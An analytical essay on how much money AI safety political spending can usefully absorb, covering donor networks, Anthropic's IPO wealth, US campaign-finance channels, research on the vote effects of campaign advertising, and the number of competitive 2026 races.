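# How much money AI safety politics can usefully absorb in a year

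## The claim that politics can absorb large sums, and how to test it

AI safety politics is the effort to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through elections, lobbying and public persuasion. In the United States, it became a contest between large donors during the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded largely by the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the president of OpenAI, backed candidates who want light federal rules on AI that override state laws. A rival network, Public First, backed candidates who want stronger safeguards, and has received money from the AI company Anthropic and its staff. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a handful of their executives and investors made more than $180 million in political donations ahead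 of the midterms.

Much larger sums may follow. The AI boom has made a number of people who worry about AI very rich, and some writers on AI safety want them to put billions of dollars into politics.

### The case for billions

Proponents argue that media and politics could absorb several billion dollars almost at once, while research, which AI safety donors usually fund, slowly grows large enough to use the rest. Only a few thousand people work on reducing AI risk, and a few dozen grantmakers decide which of them get money, so a donor with several billion dollars for research would soon run out of people to fund. Campaigning, advertising and film-making already employ people who know how to reach tens of millions of voters, so a donor wouldn't have to build these industries first. They have also handled sums of this order before. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, for example, spent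 about $1.1 billion.

Proponents would want to spend money on politics even if safety research could grow faster. Research changes what AI companies do only if they adopt it, and a company racing others may decline to. A law can require every company to act. Most Americans tell pollsters they favour AI safeguards, but few count AI among the issues that decide their vote. Proponents plan to use advertising and organizing to draw voters' attention to AI, so that this mild preference becomes pressure on Congress.

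A related argument starts from how little Americans spend on politics. Candidates, parties, committees and small donors spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections, compared with the roughly $12 billion Americans spent on almonds that year. The oil industry takes in about $500 billion a year and has strong views about regulation, yet it has never spent close to 2 percent of that on elections. The cryptocurrency industry then tried spending on a new scale through Fairshake, its network of committees, which raised about $260 million for the 2024 elections, roughly three times what the pro-Israel group AIPAC raised. Most of the money came from a few firms and investors, and both presidential candidates courted the industry that year. If so few donors could become that large a force in American politics, a few others presumably could too.

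The two arguments are hard to reconcile. Existing infrastructure can absorb billions only if politics is large, but the almond comparison requires politics to be so small that a few hundred million dollars can dominate it. If $260 million was enough to make one industry feared in both parties, a donor with $5 billion has no obvious use for the other $4.7 billion. The small size of politics is an equally good reason to expect high returns on the early dollars and to expect those returns to run out early.

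The total may also be low because companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake looked for more ways to buy political results and found none worth the price. The almond figure is as consistent with this explanation as with an overlooked bargain. Only evidence about what additional spending achieves can show which is right.

### Where the money would come from

The largest new fortunes in question are those of Anthropic's founders and staff. The company went public at $83 a share on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported at the closing that the offering raised about $93.5 billion and that seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately. Almost all of this cash went to the company. Existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion, so the offering put a market price on the insiders'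 wealth but turned little of it into money they can give away.

How much of that wealth could reach politics depends on which pool it sits in. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns outright, holds 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out lobbying and political giving, in the US or abroad, as uses of that equity.
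- About half of the staff take part in a donation programme under which Anthropic adds one or three shares for each share that an employee pledges. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, with the stock at $95.
- The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their personal equity, which comes to $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money.

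TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion for the whole windfall includes the fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but excludes the founders. Almost all of this is therefore the money least available for politics. Anthropic has closed the fund to political use. The staff pledges and the match are gifts to charity, and many will pass through donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charities to receive later. These gifts can pay for research on AI policy but not for campaign advertisements.

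Another pool of money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which holds equity worth roughly $180 billion. It too is a charity and cannot legally take part in elections. Its ties to OpenAI also make it unlikely to fund a campaign to regulate the company, whose president is a main funder of the opposing network.

That leaves the founders' personal shares and whatever employees have not pledged. If 80 percent of the founders' equity is worth $112 billion, they hold another $28 billion outside the pledge, and no law stops a founder who is a citizen or permanent resident from spending all of it on elections. Temporary restrictions on the shares delay when this money can be used. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Restrictions on the founders' shares last up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, though some may lift about halfway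 through. Most of this wealth came too late for the 2026 midterms but will become usable during the run-up to the 2028 elections. Its value may be different by then, as the stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later.

Anthropic's founders have so far given modest sums to politics. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Public records show that another co-founder, Tom Brown, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund (Shultz 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*). That fund is a general Republican super PAC, so not all of the founders' political giving can be counted as AI safety money.

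Still, a lack of money is unlikely to hold AI safety politics back. One percent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, about six times the Campaign Legal Center's count for the 2026 cycle. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the valuations of the leading US AI firms add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that estimate but also quotes Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, as cautioning that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

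### What absorptive capacity means

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field or channel can spend in a given period before additional dollars would do more good elsewhere. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which a field can absorb any amount that people are willing to bill for. People who argue about spending billions on politics often treat three different questions as one.

Can the money be spent? In politics the answer is nearly always yes. Television stations, digital platforms and consultants will take almost any budget.

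The test is whether the spending changes an outcome. A committee could spend $50 million on advertisements and consultants in a district that one party always wins by thirty points, and the same person would still go to Congress.

A donor needs to know whether the money can be spent, whether it would improve political outcomes, and whether it would do more good than the next-best use. Existing political infrastructure helps answer only the first question. A campaign might slightly raise the chance of a good law and still be a poor use of money if the same dollars would have done more in safety research or in the following election.

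The marginal return of a channel is the good that one more dollar does, given what donors have already spent there. A donor should keep adding money to each channel until its marginal return falls to that of the best alternative. Let *B*(*x*) be the good that a channel does when it receives *x* dollars a year, and let *r* be the good that a dollar does in the best alternative. The channel's annual ceiling is the *x* at which *B′*(*x*) = *r*. The channel can still take more money above that level, but the extra money would do more good elsewhere.

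How fast returns fall matters as much as how high they start. Suppose a hypothetical channel already receives $20 million a year, and the next dollar does ten times as much good there as in the alternative. If the marginal return halves each time total spending doubles, it falls to the level of the alternative at $200 million a year. If it halves with every additional $20 million, it reaches that level at about $86 million. If the channel is twice as effective as donors had thought, those totals rise to $400 million and about $106 million. In that case, two donors who agree on how well political money works today could still differ about fourfold on how much to give, because they expect returns to fall at different rates.

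Three complications affect any estimate made this way. First, some channels may have returns that rise before they fall. A lobbying group may get a hearing with twenty staff but not with two, so a donor who stopped at the first disappointing result would stop too soon. Second, channels affect each other. A legislator may listen more closely to a lobbyist whose allies spend money in elections, so the best budget for each channel depends on the others' budgets. Third, *r* differs between donors because it depends on what else their money could do, including waiting for a better year. A donor with $10 million can put all of it into the best research project available, but one with $10 billion will exhaust the best projects in every field, which lowers *r* and raises the ceiling for politics.

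### The legal channels

American law sorts political money by the kind of organization that receives it, and each kind has its own limits.

| Channel | What it may take | What the money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard money (gifts to a candidate's campaign) | $3,500 per person per election in 2025–26; nothing from corporations | Almost anything the campaign needs |
| Super PAC | Unlimited sums from people and companies, except federal contractors and foreign nationals | Support or attack candidates, without giving to them or coordinating with them |
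| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Unlimited sums; no tax deduction; donors usually stay private | Unlimited lobbying, issue advertising, some election work |
| 501(c)(3) charity | Unlimited sums; tax-deductible | Research, public education, limited lobbying; no part in election campaigns |
| Lobbying | No cap on what a company or a 501(c)(4) may spend | Direct contact with legislators and officials, subject to registration and disclosure |

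Candidates prefer hard money because they control it and because broadcasters must sell them airtime cheaply. Great wealth helps least here, since one person can give a candidate at most $7,000 in a cycle, split between the primary and the general election. A billionaire who gave the maximum to one candidate in each of the roughly 470 House and Senate contests of 2026 would spend about $3.3 million. A thousand engineers who each gave $7,000 to the same candidate would supply $7 million, a very large sum for a House campaign. Hard money grows with the number of committed donors, so Anthropic's 5,300 employees may matter more here than its seven founders.

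Charities can take the largest gifts on the best terms, but they face the tightest limits on political spending. Tax law forbids them to support or oppose candidates and limits their lobbying. A charity that chooses the tax code's fixed formula may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, however large its budget. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but election work cannot be its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending. Only super PACs can take unlimited gifts and spend all of the money on elections. A plan to put billions into elections would therefore have to rely mostly on super PACs, which pay higher advertising rates than candidates and cannot consult the campaigns they support.

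Tax law favors gifts to charities over gifts to political groups. Suppose a donor with an income of $10 million gives $2 million in cash to a charity in 2026. The first $50,000 of the gift, equal to 0.5 percent of the donor's income, is not deductible. The remaining $1.95 million reduces federal tax by 35 cents on the dollar, or $682,500, so the gift costs the donor about $1.32 million. At the same cost to the donor, a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC would receive only $1.32 million. Political work would therefore have to be about one and a half times as useful per dollar as the charity's work to do as much good. The gap is wider for shares that have risen in value, because a donor who gives them to a charity also avoids capital gains tax.

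Some experienced donors think it clears this bar easily. By one rough estimate, a dollar to a 501(c)(4) is worth 1.5 dollars to a charity, a dollar to a super PAC is worth two to a 501(c)(4), and a dollar of hard money is worth two to a super PAC. Together, these ratios make hard money six times as valuable as charitable money, before accounting for taxes. The figures are guesses, and they apply to donors with modest sums and plans that elections can serve. They cannot hold for a billion dollars, because a donor can give each candidate only $7,000 in hard money.

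### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

Anthropic's political giving shows how much the restrictions on a donation can matter. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the Public First network. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, though newspapers had reported the gift as funding for the midterms. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In July it gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) then stated that the group could not spend either gift on influencing elections, whether federal, state or local.

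The restriction considerably changes the balance between the two networks. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports the group's 30 June announcement that it had raised more than $80 million. The July gift brings the total to at least $100 million, which looks close to the $125 million that Leading the Future claimed to have raised by the time of Transformer's report. Without Anthropic's $40 million, about $60 million remains for elections, and the rule on primary activity may further limit how much of the money that passed through the 501(c)(4) can be spent on them. A donor who concluded from the headlines that the safety side had enough election money would have underestimated what another dollar could do there.

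The restricted money still has some electoral value. If a 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its spending, every dollar it spends on public education lets it spend almost another dollar from other donors on election work. The distinction between the two is also unclear. Transformer describes an advertisement from the group which said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to phone and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it need not count as political activity under the tax rules, though Gottheimer probably welcomed it. For some months, politicians also believed that Anthropic's fortune was backing Public First in the midterms. That belief may have reassured candidates who favoured regulation, at no cost in election spending.

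A single estimate of how much money politics can absorb would be misleading, because the money comes with different restrictions. Some can pay for a super PAC's advertisements, some only for lobbying and education, and some only for charitable work. Each kind has its own limit on how much can be absorbed, and a surplus of one does little to relieve a shortage of another.

Several limits could keep those ceilings far below what donors can supply. Voters may barely respond to another round of campaign spending. Few races are close, and few legislators decide what happens to an AI bill. Wealthy opponents can match each dollar, and committees buying airtime in the same weeks drive up its price. Lobbyists can usually get meetings, but those meetings may not change votes. All of these channels also rely on the same small pool of people who know something about AI and can run a campaign or draft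 a bill. The evidence on how tightly each limit binds is mixed. If returns held up at high spending in even one channel, the case for billions would be partly right.

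## How votes respond to additional campaign spending

Television advertising takes about 45 percent of a typical congressional campaign's budget, and campaigns also pay for mail, phone calls, online ads and visits to voters' homes. Spending much more money on elections is useful only if more of this activity wins more votes. The research on this seems to conflict. Field experiments put the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections at about zero, while comparisons of election returns show that candidates gain votes when they air more television ads than their opponents.

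### Experiments on mail, phone calls and canvassing

Campaigns tend to contact people who might support them anyway, so a simple comparison of contacted and uncontacted voters cannot show what the contact achieved. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters from its list, and researchers compare them with the rest.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies, most of them randomized, and added nine of their own. In the earlier studies, contact in the last two months before a general election raised support for the candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. By that estimate, a campaign wins over about one in 800 voters it contacts. On the most optimistic reading of the data, it wins over one in 175.

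Face-to-face conversation should be the most persuasive kind of contact, but few of the earlier studies had measured its effect precisely. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran experiments with Working America, a union-backed canvassing organization, during two elections in 2015 and the 2016 general election. The organization recruited voters into an online survey on many subjects, then sent canvassers to visit them with either a political message or a placebo message. Later surveys compared the two groups. With these studies included, personal contact near a general election had an average effect of 0.58 points, and the interval of −0.50 to 1.66 again included zero.

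Poor canvassing does not explain this, since the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. In North Carolina in 2016, it raised turnout by nearly two points among the people it urged to vote. Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers would have gained fewer net votes by trying to change minds. However, turnout work is also limited, because a candidate has only so many supporters who might stay at home.

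They attribute the null result to party labels. By the last weeks of a general election, most voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard the main arguments from the news. Fewer voters than in the past hold views that conflict with their party's, so a campaign can tell voters little that would make them switch.

Some evidence counts against saturation as an explanation. If voters were saturated, one more leaflet might achieve nothing in a household that had already received a hundred, even though the hundred together may have changed some minds. But most voters in the canvassing experiments had received no other persuasive visit, and contact did change votes in hotly contested ballot measures. If Kalla and Broockman are right that saturation isn't the cause, returns in general elections are low from the first dollar rather than high at first and then falling, and a donor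 would gain little by entering a race before others had spent there.

One of the two exceptions they found arises when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and a campaign works hard to identify the voters who would object to it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters individually and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The mailing moved their vote by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, flyers attacked the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment showed that the flyers helped the Democrat among black voters but hurt him among white voters, so the canvassers removed many white voters from their lists.

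Strategies of this kind are hard to expand. Most voters don't answer surveys, so a campaign can't learn each voter's views, and an experiment large enough to find a responsive group is expensive and takes months. AI may also be a poor subject for them. Abortion is a familiar issue on which many people already hold firm views, but few voters have a settled opinion on federal AI rules that a mailing could use to persuade them to vote against their party.

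The other exception is contact long before election day, which often has an effect that then fades.

These results are weaker evidence about the effects of large-scale advertising. Only two of the estimates from the last two months before a general election are for television ads: −0.39 points (interval −2.15 to 1.37) and 1.22 points (interval −2.29 to 4.72). Neither experiment could have reliably detected a half-point effect, which is enough to decide a close race. Most of the experiments also measured the effect of a single contact, and many effects too small to detect could add up over a campaign.

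### Television advertising in more than 4,500 races

In 2022 the political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw published a much larger study of television advertising in the American Political Science Review. They compared county election results with the advertising in five presidential elections, 331 Senate races, 226 races for governor, 3,859 House races and 237 races for other statewide offices between 2000 and 2018. They measured the ad advantage, which is the number of broadcast ads aired for one side minus the number for the other, over the last 64 days of the campaign. It includes ads from candidates, parties and outside groups.

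The study used two designs to separate the effect of ads from the reasons campaigns buy them. The first follows counties from one election to the next, adjusting for each county's usual leaning and each state's swing in each year. In House races, it also adjusts for the strength of the candidates in each district. These adjustments remove most of the apparent effect of ads. When the only adjustment is for the year, 100 extra ads appear to raise a presidential candidate's vote share by 0.158 points, compared with 0.027 points after the full adjustments.

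Even then, campaigns might be advertising in places where their private polls show them gaining. The second design deals with this by comparing neighbouring counties in the same state that lie in different media markets. A media market is an area served by the same local television stations. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania, for example, are both largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58 percent of their vote in 2012. Indiana County belongs to the Pittsburgh market and Cambria County to the Johnstown–Altoona market, so their residents may see different numbers of ads. Campaigns are unlikely to set their Pittsburgh budgets with Indiana County in mind. This design lowers the presidential estimate to 0.018 points. The three researchers also checked whether later advertising appeared to affect earlier results, which would have pointed to a hidden difference between the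 counties, and found that it generally did not.

Ads had larger effects in races for lower offices:

| Office | Gain in vote share from a 100-ad advantage (points) | Gain from moving between extremes of ad advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
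| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

The ranges in the middle column come from the two designs. The right-hand column shows the effect of moving from three standard deviations below the average ad advantage to three above it, among neighbouring counties. Few campaigns will achieve a swing that large, so these figures are a rough upper bound on what television did in the elections studied.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw attribute the pattern to how little voters know about candidates for lower office. In one set of surveys, 47 percent of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. The same number of extra ads reduced such "don't know" answers about 16 times as much for House candidates as for presidential ones.

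Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, made a similar border comparison for the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, using ratings data to estimate how many people saw each ad. When the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin rose by about half a point. Because each point of vote share a candidate gains is a point the opponent loses, this equals a gain of about a quarter of a point in vote share, which is close to the presidential estimate of Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw.

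The two teams disagree about how ads produce this effect. Spenkuch and Toniatti found almost no change in total turnout, but they found in voter records that registered Democrats became more likely to vote relative to registered Republicans where the Democrat had the larger share of the advertising. They conclude that this could account for most of the change in vote shares. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found no such shift in neighbouring counties. They also found that ads for one office did not consistently help the same party's candidates for other offices, as they should if they were bringing partisans to the polls. The disagreement matters for a donor who hopes to influence primaries, because an ad that brings more Democrats to the polls does little to help one Democrat beat another.

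Two studies' estimates of the cost per vote are of the same order of magnitude. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that a vote in the 2008 presidential election cost about $170. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimate $365 for a presidential vote, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor, at the ad prices of the period. At $200 a vote, a Senate candidate who outspends an opponent by $2 million on ads gains about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed the result in several recent races.

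Spenkuch and Toniatti compare the cost per vote of television advertising with that of efforts to get supporters to the polls. Mail and commercial phone banks produce a vote for about $100 to $200, while volunteer phone banks and door-to-door canvassing do so for $30 to $50. But the cheapest methods are the hardest to expand because they depend on volunteers. A donor with a few hundred thousand dollars may be able to win votes at $50 each, but one with $100 million will soon run out of volunteers and have to pay television's cost per vote.

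These effects are small enough to be consistent with the experiments. An advantage of 1,000 ads raises a House candidate's vote share by about 0.8 points, which is within the confidence intervals of both television experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected. Television ads probably move votes in general elections, but by too little for most experiments to detect.

### Whether returns fall as advertising rises

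The estimates above assume that every ad is equally effective. If that were true no matter how many ads had already run, additional spending would keep winning votes at the same cost per vote as long as airtime was available at the same price.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw tested whether additional ads gain fewer votes as advertising increases. After they removed the differences between counties and border pairs, the relationship between ad advantage and vote share was close to a straight line. A more detailed analysis in their appendix also showed little evidence of diminishing returns. Additional ads gained fewer votes only at very high levels of advertising, and even there the candidate's vote share almost always kept rising. Spenkuch and Toniatti likewise found roughly constant returns to the number of ads each voter saw in presidential elections.

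This is good evidence that campaign ads keep working when the airwaves are crowded, contrary to common belief. It covers a wide range of presidential advertising, including battleground markets where viewers saw hundreds of ads. Donors therefore need a reason other than crowded airwaves to expect returns to collapse after the first few million dollars in a race.

The evidence is weaker for the sums that some AI safety donors have in mind. In the average county, viewers could see about 450 ads for the Democratic House candidate and 375 for the Republican over the last two months of the campaign. The ad advantage had a standard deviation of about 560 ads across counties, and the largest in the data was about 7,400. A super PAC that bought many times the usual amount in one district would be relying on a linear estimate based mostly on much smaller campaigns. Large advantages are also rare where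 total advertising is heaviest, because opponents there tend to match each other's ads. Spenkuch and Toniatti also point out that the effect can't stay linear indefinitely, since a district has a finite number of voters to win over.

Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, models congressional elections and assumes that spending has diminishing returns. The effect of a committee's spending on its candidate's appeal to voters is proportional to a power of the amount spent, with an exponent between zero and one. If the exponent were one half, a committee would have to quadruple its spending to double its effect. Cox rules out constant returns because they would make all money on one side interchangeable, so only one committee per side would spend and the others would rely on it.

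Several committees often support the same candidate, which is indirect evidence of diminishing returns, but committees may have other motives for spending. A committee that wants a future legislator's gratitude, for example, must spend its own money, even if an ally's money would win just as many votes. The direct measurements by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw are therefore better evidence of how voters respond to spending than the model's assumption.

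Cox found that super PACs' legal independence from candidates did not make their spending less effective, so they may not be a poor substitute for hard money. Candidates know who the donors are, so a super PAC can influence them without explicit coordination. Other work found that outside spending had no statistically detectable effect on the results of House elections from 2010 to 2014, whether an incumbent was running or the seat was open. But outside groups choose the closest races and often oppose each other there, which could hide a real effect of each group's ads.

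### How quickly the effects of ads fade

The effect of ads fades too quickly for a campaign to build up support over two years by advertising steadily. Eleven months before the 2006 election for governor of Texas, Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomize the timing of its television ads across 18 media markets. The ads had a large effect on support for Perry, but it almost disappeared within one or two weeks.

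Kalla and Broockman set this result beside those of a mail experiment and their own study of canvassing in Ohio. In each case they could compare early contact with contact close to the election. The effects are in percentage points:

| Election and form of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured nearer the election | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
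| State legislative races, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Ohio Senate 2016, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. Campaigns that test their messages in the spring and measure the response a few days later will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of the same messages in the autumn, as will donors who judge a political group by such tests.

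Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found the same pattern in election returns. Summer ads had no effect on the result, but ads in September and October did, and the effect was about the same in both months.

Persuasive advertising can therefore affect a general election during about nine weeks every two years. Primaries add further periods, since states hold them on different dates. In an odd-numbered year, a group can save its money or spend it on staff and research, but ads it runs that year can't win votes in the next year's election. Any annual ceiling on useful spending on election advertising must therefore be an average of years when a great deal of money is useful and years when very little is.

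The effects of issue ads may fade even faster. A later field experiment by Kalla and Broockman found that the effect of televised issue ads decayed within a day. This matters for money that donors have barred from use in elections, as Anthropic did with its gifts to Public First Action. If a 501(c)(4) spends such money on television ads to make voters care about AI, it may have to keep running them until Congress votes.

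### Primary elections

Primary voters choose among candidates of the same party, so they can't rely on the party label, and many know little about any of them. Both facts should make advertising more effective. They also make primaries attractive to a single-issue donor, who can back the candidate with better views on AI without helping either party.

Experiments support this in part. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 4.5 points across seven estimates from primaries, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4. The individual estimates ranged from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 points for in-person visits by the candidate, though the estimate for visits has an enormous margin of error. The most precise estimate, for mail, was 1.4 points. The average effect for ballot measures, which also lack a party label, was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Contact probably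 persuades people in primaries, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, used surveys of more than 800,000 people between 2000 and 2016 to measure how television ads aimed at one state's voters changed voting intentions in neighboring states. Some media markets cross state lines, so people see ads meant for voters next door. Before Virginia's primary on 1 March 2016, for example, people in the Maryland suburbs of Washington saw ads aimed at Virginians. Maryland did not vote until 26 April, so the candidates had little reason to target its residents yet.

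They estimated the effect of ten additional ads per person in an evenly matched race between two candidates. Positive ads raised a candidate's vote share by 1.7 to 3.0 points and negative ads by 0.4 to 4.1, depending on how long before a state's primary they assumed candidates start targeting it. They compared these effects with two earlier studies of presidential general elections, which imply that the same number of ads would gain a candidate 1.5 points in one study and 4.2 to 5.8 points in the other. By this comparison, primary voters are no easier to persuade than general election voters, and may be somewhat harder.

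Comparison with the border studies, however, suggests that ads are more effective in primaries. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that ten extra ads per person widened a presidential candidate's margin by 0.22 to 0.30 points, which means vote share rose by only 0.11 to 0.15 points. Bird and Peress's estimate for positive ads in primaries is more than ten times as large. Some of that gap must come from the methods. Bird and Peress used polls taken during the campaign, so some of the effects they measured may have faded before the vote, while the border studies used actual votes. The two comparisons therefore don't establish that primary ads are ten times as effective or that they have no advantage.

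Bird and Peress also found that attack ads can help their target. When several candidates are running, voters look for signs of who has a chance, and an attack is a sign that a rival takes the candidate seriously. Candidates high in the polls lost support when other strong candidates attacked them, but those low in the polls typically gained. In surveys from 2000 and 2004, attacks on candidates with little chance of winning raised respondents' estimates of that chance. A super PAC that attacks a little-known candidate over AI policy could therefore spend heavily and end up helping that candidate.

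Presidential primaries are an imperfect guide to House primaries because they receive months of national news coverage, while a House primary may receive almost none. Ads should therefore give House primary voters more new information. Direct evidence is scarce. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on campaign money, looked at 21 House primaries from 2020 in competitive districts where no incumbent was running. The candidate who spent less won close to 30 percent of them, compared with 12 percent of House general elections.

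That comparison can't show how much spending helps a candidate, because six or so upsets are too few for a firm estimate and donors give more to candidates who already look likely to win. Fundraising in House primaries is also very unequal, especially for open seats, largely because many candidates have little chance of winning. The comparison does show that candidates can often win primaries against better-funded rivals, so a donor can't count on a win just by spending the most.

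The case for spending in House primaries rests mainly on evidence that ads work best where voters know least. The House figure of 0.08 points per 100 ads comes from general elections. It is a reasonable minimum for primaries, where the true figure could be several times higher.

### From votes to the chance of winning

Even if each ad wins the same number of votes, those votes matter much more in some races than in others. A donor who wants a particular candidate in Congress gains nothing when that candidate wins by 21 points instead of 20.

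Suppose a candidate's expected margin is *m* percentage points, and the final margin varies around it in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If advertising moves the margin by a small amount, the chance of winning rises by about

(margin shift) × *φ*(*m*/*σ*)/*σ*

where *φ* is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve at a given distance from its centre. The curve is highest when *m* is zero, because a tied race has the greatest chance of ending within a point or two. It falls quickly as the expected margin grows.

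At 0.08 points per 100 ads, a 1,000-ad advantage in a House race raises the candidate's vote share by 0.8 points and moves the margin by 1.6. If *σ* is 5 points and the race is tied, the formula shows the ads raising the chance of winning by 1.6 × 0.399/5, or about 13 percentage points. If the expected margin is 15 points, the density falls from 0.399 to 0.0044, and the same ads add about 0.14 percentage points. The ads win the same number of votes in both races but raise the chance of winning about 90 times as much in the tied one.

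The result depends heavily on how predictable the race is. The following table gives the increase in the chance of winning, in percentage points, from the same 1,000-ad advantage:

| Expected margin | *σ* = 5 points | *σ* = 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 points | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 points | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 15 points | 0.14 | 1.4 |

With more uncertainty, ads are worth less in a tied race and more in a lopsided one. At a *σ* of 8, ads in a tied race are worth about six times as much as ads in a race with a 15-point margin, instead of 90 times. This favours spending on primaries, where polls are scarce and many voters decide late. A donor can't be as sure which primaries are close, but fewer of them are hopeless.

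Returns also diminish within a single race. In the tied contest with a *σ* of 5, the first 1,000-ad advantage raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 63 percent. A second 1,000 adds 11 percentage points, a third adds 9, and a fifth adds less than 5, bringing the chance to about 95 percent. Each batch wins the same number of votes, but later batches add less to the chance of winning because the candidate would probably have won without them.

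A donor should therefore stop adding ads in one race when the same money would raise the chance of winning more in another. A donor with a small budget can spend only on races that are nearly tied. With a larger budget, the donor can build bigger leads in those races and then buy ads in races with wider expected margins, where each dollar achieves less. How quickly returns fall as the budget grows depends on how many races are close, and on how many of those have candidates who would vote differently on AI in Congress.

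## How many races and legislators are worth money

### Competitive general elections

Several independent forecasters rate every congressional race by how likely each party is to win it. On 23 October 2026, eleven days before the midterms, the Cook Political Report's ratings showed 50 competitive races among the 435 House seats: 17 toss-ups, 16 leaning Democratic and 17 leaning Republican. Stanton (2026), in *Map Shows Closest House Races as Cook Shifts 19 Seats Toward Democrats*, compared these figures with those of two other forecasters. Sabato's Crystal Ball, at the University of Virginia, had 48 competitive races, including 12 toss-ups. FiftyPlusOne, which uses a statistical model, had 36, including eight toss-ups.

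Many of the races rated "lean" were probably already settled. *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) compares Cook's final ratings with midterm results from 2010 to 2022. The president's party won fewer than 2 percent of the House seats that leaned towards the opposition and about 86 percent of those that leaned its own way. By that record, the 16 seats leaning Democratic in 2026 were nearly certain to go to the Democrats, and only about 34 House races were in doubt.

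The result suggests that the ratings also missed some close races. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Cook expected Democrats to win between 227 and 237 House seats, but NBC projected at least 258 on election night. To reach 258, Democrats had to win every seat Cook had rated a toss-up or leaning Republican, plus at least four it had rated safer for Republicans. A donor who bought ads only in toss-up districts would have missed the seats in the other two groups.

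The list of close races also changes during the weeks when ads matter most. The Crystal Ball rated 21 House races as toss-ups on 22 September (Kondik 2026, *Rating Changes Toward Democrats Across the Board*) and 12 by 20 October. A group that reserved airtime in September would have bought ads in some races that were no longer close when the ads ran.

Cook's final list had six Senate toss-ups (Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and Texas), and the Crystal Ball's had none. South Carolina was on neither list, yet elected a Democrat. Morris and Marriner followed the 12 closest Senate races, so ten is a reasonable round number for those in which money might have mattered. Adding the House races gives about 60 competitive general elections out of roughly 470.

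### Primaries in safe seats

In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary voters choose the member of Congress. Forecasters rate few primaries, so a donor has to estimate how many are close.

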